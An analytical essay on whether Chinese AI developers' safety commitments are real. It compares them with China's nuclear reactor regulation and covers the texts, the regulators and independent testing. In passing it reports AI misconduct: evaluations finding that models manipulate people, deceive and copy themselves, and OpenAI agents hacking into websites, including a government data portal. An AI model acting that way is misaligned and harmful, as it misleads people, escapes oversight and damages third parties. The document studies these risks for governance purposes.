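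Chinese AI safety commitments are less precisely defined than a reactor's radioactivity limits. A reading in gigabecquerels means the same thing in Guangdong and Normandy, even if regulators set different limits. Dangerous AI capabilities have no agreed unit of measurement, so a developer that sets its own threshold usually designs the test for it as well.

Chinese AI developers began making safety commitments in 2024. As with reactors, the evidence on these commitments comes from three levels: the wording of the texts, a body with power over the companies, and conduct that outsiders can check.

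### What the texts promise

On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the UK and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The only Chinese one was Zhipu, a Beijing developer now known abroad as Z.ai. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, has the full text under *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company must set thresholds for intolerable risk, explain how it chose them, and state what it will do if a model reaches one. In the extreme, it must "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". The companies also agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

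The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, reports that the creators of the Seoul text had also approached other Chinese companies, and doubts that those companies were absent for lack of interest. Days before the Paris summit, the British government updated the list, and MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, reported a significant increase in Chinese names, including MiniMax.

| Text | Date | Who issued or signed it | Most demanding point |
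|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments (Seoul) | May 2024 | 16 companies, including Zhipu; others later | Do not develop or deploy a model whose risks stay above the threshold |
| AI Safety Governance Framework | September 2024, revised in 2025 and 2026 | A standards committee under the internet regulator | Match countermeasures to the level of risk |
| AI Safety Commitments | December 2024 | 17 Chinese companies | Test models before release |
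| Frontier AI Risk Management Framework | July 2025 | Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI | Suspend development or deployment beyond a red line |
| AI Security and Safety Commitments Framework | July 2025 | A Chinese research network, with five new company signatories | Prevent misuse in high-risk scenarios |

The companies signed the December 2024 commitments through the AI Industry Alliance, whose secretariat is the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry. The English version in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) lists Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, Zhipu and DeepSeek, under a mistranslated name, among the signatories. The signatories promised to set up safety teams, protect data and infrastructure, be open about their models' limits, and have experts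 attack each model before release to find its weaknesses.

A second article from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that the Chinese commitments closely resemble the Seoul text, but they omit its most demanding clause. The signatories promised to define "realistic safety risk baselines" but not to stop if a model exceeds one, and they set no date for publishing a framework. China's 1991 reactor design code had a similar weakness. It was strict about single failures but only advisory about a melting core.

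CAICT led a revision, which it presented in Shanghai on 26 July 2025 on behalf of the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network that calls itself China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025) added promises on international cooperation and on preventing misuse in dangerous fields. In December the companies had also promised to assess "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, but the July version does not contain that phrase. The drafters may have thought that the general clause on risk management covered it, but a reader who compares only the headings would miss the change, as with the exceptions to the single-failure criterion.

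The Chinese text closest to the Seoul commitments is a framework by Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute that also builds AI models, and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety. It sets yellow lines, which are early warnings, and red lines, beyond which a developer should suspend work on the model or withdraw it. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), the framework recommends analysing risks from before training, when developers can try to predict a model's abilities from its size, until after release. The two organisations offer it as an example for other developers, which don't have to follow it.

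The government's own framework comes from TC260, a standards committee under the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the first version as a "toolbox" rather than new law. Version 2.0, released on 15 September 2025, refined the classification of risks and introduced grades for them, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) thinks version 2.0 could preview technical standards and possibly regulations. Version 3.0 came out a year after version 2.0, shortly before Xi Jinping met Donald Trump in Washington. The framework looks like a HAD guide, except that a nuclear operator that departs from a HAD guide must prove its own method is safe, and an AI developer that departs from the framework doesn't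 have to.

### A regulator for what chatbots say

The CAC does have power over AI companies. Since August 2023, a company that offers the Chinese public a chatbot capable of influencing opinion has had to carry out a security assessment and register with the authorities, who can delay the launch. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes Chinese labs as treating safety largely as compliance, under regulators who focus on controlling content. The government keeps adding binding rules of this kind, including a 2026 ban on AI partners for minors (Concordia AI, *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*).

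The NNSA gets involved much earlier, before construction of a reactor begins. The 2023 AI rules apply only once a service opens to the Chinese public, so a company can train a model and use it internally without being subject to them. The rules also do little about open weights. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and many Chinese developers publish them so that anyone can run the model on their own computers. New export controls on AI followed in October 2026, but Concordia AI wrote in its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, that it does not expect them to end open-weight releases.

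Chinese law does not yet require developers to test AI models for dangerous abilities. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* found that the late 2025 revision of the Cybersecurity Law added no binding duties for developers. In the autumn of 2026, the regulator drew attention to biological risks and to loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Legal experts also circulated drafts of an AI law that autumn. China passed a nuclear safety law 33 years after founding its nuclear regulator, the NNSA, but the cabinet gave the NNSA licensing powers after two years. The cabinet could likewise give an AI regulator licensing powers over dangerous models without waiting for the legislature.

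American developers don't need a licence to train a model or, in general, to release one, but their promises are acquiring some legal force. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes a wider trend of laws that base reporting duties on such documents. A Chinese company that breaks the December commitments would answer only to CAICT, which cannot punish it and has some interest in keeping its signatories.

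### What outsiders can check

Zhipu signed the commitments at Seoul, so it should have published a safety framework by February 2025. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, lists twelve developers that have published such a policy, and none of them is Chinese. The list dates from September 2025 or later, because it includes a Google document from that month. IBM, Mistral, Samsung, Inflection AI and Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute also signed at Seoul and are not on the list either.

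In July 2025, DeepSeek and some other signatories of the December commitments apparently described on a CAICT website how they had carried out the commitments. These descriptions resemble the national reports under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, but no foreign reviewers send back questions.

Independent tests are a better source. CAICT invites companies to register for safety assessments, and ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* records the first batch for 2026. A company that expects a bad result can choose not to register, but some results are unflattering. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a state-affiliated think tank found that most of the coding models it tested lacked safeguards against use in cyberattacks. The NNSA's public complaints about welders and builders were also useful because they disclosed problems.

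Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, tested recent models for Shanghai AI Laboratory in seven areas, including cyberattacks, deception and self-copying. None of the models crossed a red line, but many reached the yellow zone, particularly for their ability to manipulate people. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) updated the work that February under the same title. Concordia AI, which runs a separate monitoring platform, reported in May 2026 that protections against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. By August its risk indices had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold. Both groups of testers use their own scales, and the developers haven't promised to act on them.

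Open-weight AI models are easier to check than reactors in one respect. Anyone with enough computing power can download a model and repeat the tests, while nobody outside Yangjiang could have found the missing entry in the pump log. But the finished model doesn't show whether the company tested it before release, what the company found, or whether an engineer objected. Users can also often remove the safeguards by training it further.

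The Future of Life Institute is an American group that campaigns on AI risk and favours strict rules, and its scoring probably rewards companies that write a lot about safety in English. Even so, its *AI Safety Index* (2025) places the Chinese companies Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba in the same tier as the American companies xAI and Meta, well behind Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. All five companies in that tier had major gaps in disclosing their risk assessments and in protecting whistleblowers.

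The better-documented Western frameworks are also hard to check. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve of them on 65 criteria and found many commitments too vague for anyone to tell whether a company had kept them. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites research showing that companies had kept earlier voluntary promises unevenly, doing best at labelling AI-generated content and worst at protecting their models' weights from theft. Google DeepMind's revised framework of April 2026 still depends on the company's internal judgement, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

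### Supplier, neighbour and visiting reviewer

Researchers have often compared AI with nuclear technology, usually with the IAEA's weapons inspections in mind. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) dates the idea of an "IAEA for AI" to mid-2023 and sets out the main objections: states do not agree on the danger, software is harder to track than uranium, and the IAEA has failed. The paper disputes the last objection because most assessments credit the agency with considerable success. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes a multilateral body that would set standards, verify compliance through computer chips, and hold audits in disputed cases.

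Fewer papers start from reactor safety. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews them and finds them rather optimistic. One proposal would require a developer to prove in advance that its risks are below a set limit, as a reactor operator does in its safety analysis report. None of these works uses China's own reactor programme as its example, so this section has no published version of the comparison to check against. It also relies on a single industry, which builds a few dozen large machines under state ownership. That industry is a poor basis for predicting the behaviour of companies that release new models every few months, but it does suggest which supports to look for.

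The IAEA gave China a common text that condensed decades of other countries' practice. AI developers have no comparable experience to draw on. The Seoul commitments are the closest equivalent to a shared text, but they let each company, Western or Chinese, set its own thresholds. Governments are not close to agreeing on anything firmer. In July 2025 China proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. In Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Trump told a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed global rules that could constrain the technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

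Foreign suppliers brought much of the nuclear practice into China through operator training and the reference plant at Gravelines. Chinese AI companies build their own models, and their most important foreign suppliers sell chips, which don't come with safety practices. Washington is also trying to cut off that supply, and announced new curbs on AI chips in November 2026, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026). Chinese developers can read the safety research that American companies publish, but nobody from those companies works alongside them to explain why a test failed.

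No AI developer anywhere has a reference plant in the strict sense. A new model differs from its predecessor in ways its developer discovers only by testing it, so years of safe use of the old model are weak evidence that the new one is safe. The slow control rods at Daya Bay and the broken springs at Taishan show how quickly a reference loses its value even for reactors, where engineers can list most of the differences between a new plant and its reference.

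Hong Kong had unusual leverage over Daya Bay because it was a customer and part-owner. For Chinese AI, the closest equivalent to an outside party with safety concerns is the United States, which is also its main competitor. The two governments began a dialogue on AI in May 2026, and in September they announced regular exchanges on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), while China's State Council called it a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

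The difference in names matters less than what the channel will carry. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asks whether the agreement defines an incident and who will be at each end of the channel. Hong Kong learned why such details matter in 2010, when the rules did not require Daya Bay to promptly announce a leaking fuel rod. The US and China both have reason to worry now, because OpenAI has admitted that its agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. If such agents broke into Chinese infrastructure, Washington would need a quick way to convince Beijing that nobody had ordered it. The Shenzhen summit in November brought a promise of more cooperation on AI but no breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

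Customers could apply some pressure too. A foreign utility that buys a Hualong One can demand the design files before it pays. A company that downloads a Chinese open-weight model usually pays nothing and signs no contract with the developer, so it has little leverage. The European Union puts somewhat similar pressure on American companies through its AI Act, which sets duties for the largest models sold there. The same duties cover Chinese models in Europe, but a developer in Hangzhou with few European sales has less to lose.

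AI has no international equivalent of invited peer review, which for reactors means IRRS and OSART missions. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) cites the IAEA's safety culture review visits in its discussion of audits of AI developers. Some American companies have a partial equivalent, having privately agreed to let Britain's AI institute test models before release. Chinese companies are assessed by CAICT, which also wrote the commitments. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Such a modest start would have a precedent, since American and Chinese nuclear officials signed a safety protocol in 1981, three years before China had a nuclear regulator.

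### A signal to outsiders, or real uptake?

The wording of the July 2025 text supports the view that the commitments are mainly a signal. In the English version, companies make the commitments because self-discipline is a foundation for "gaining the trust of the international community". The Chinese version, printed directly above it, refers only to the trust of society. The drafters evidently considered what each audience wanted to read, as Zhou Ping did in 1986 when he assured Hong Kong that China's codes conformed with the IAEA's.

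AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* asks whether the network behind that text represents a national commitment or "mostly talk". China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that the Communist Party's political goals constrain what Chinese companies and scientists can do, and that parts of what the state means by AI safety are unsafe by the standards of freer societies. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security, so a company can honestly report progress on *anquan* when it has mostly improved its censorship.

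The state's own interests are the first reason to think China may adopt AI safety commitments in earnest. In July 2026 Xi warned publicly of AI "loss of control", his first known mention of the risk, according to DigiChina's *Forum*. Its contributors doubt that he meant the phrase as Western safety researchers do. But a party that values control so highly has reason to worry about software it cannot control.

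That reason may not apply to every danger. A reactor accident in China would do most of its harm there, but someone who misuses a Chinese open-weight model may do the damage in another country, and the Chinese government would then bear little of it. This is the weakest point of the comparison, and it suggests that Chinese rules on political content and on control of AI systems will mature faster than rules on what foreigners do with the weights.

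Some conduct by Chinese companies counts against these doubts. Concordia AI's briefs for October 2026 mention a new safety department at ByteDance and limits on using Kimi, a Chinese model, for cyberattacks. Zhipu's GLM-5.3 is the most instructive case. In August 2026, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reported that some American labs were slowing releases over security risks while Chinese labs pressed ahead and trained their open-weight models to be better at cyber tasks. Zhipu claimed that its models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, and presented the release as helping defenders. But according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the company held back the model's weights because of the cybersecurity risk and released the model in stages.

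The delay is the kind of evidence that counted most for reactors, a choice between safety and another goal. A developer that competes through open weights loses users to rivals while it waits, and no Chinese law is known to have required the delay. The company may also have wanted to avoid American sanctions, or to fix the flaws its model had found before attackers could use the model to find them, which would be a good reason to wait. As with the shutdown at Taishan, outsiders can't judge the decision properly because they have no published threshold to compare it with.
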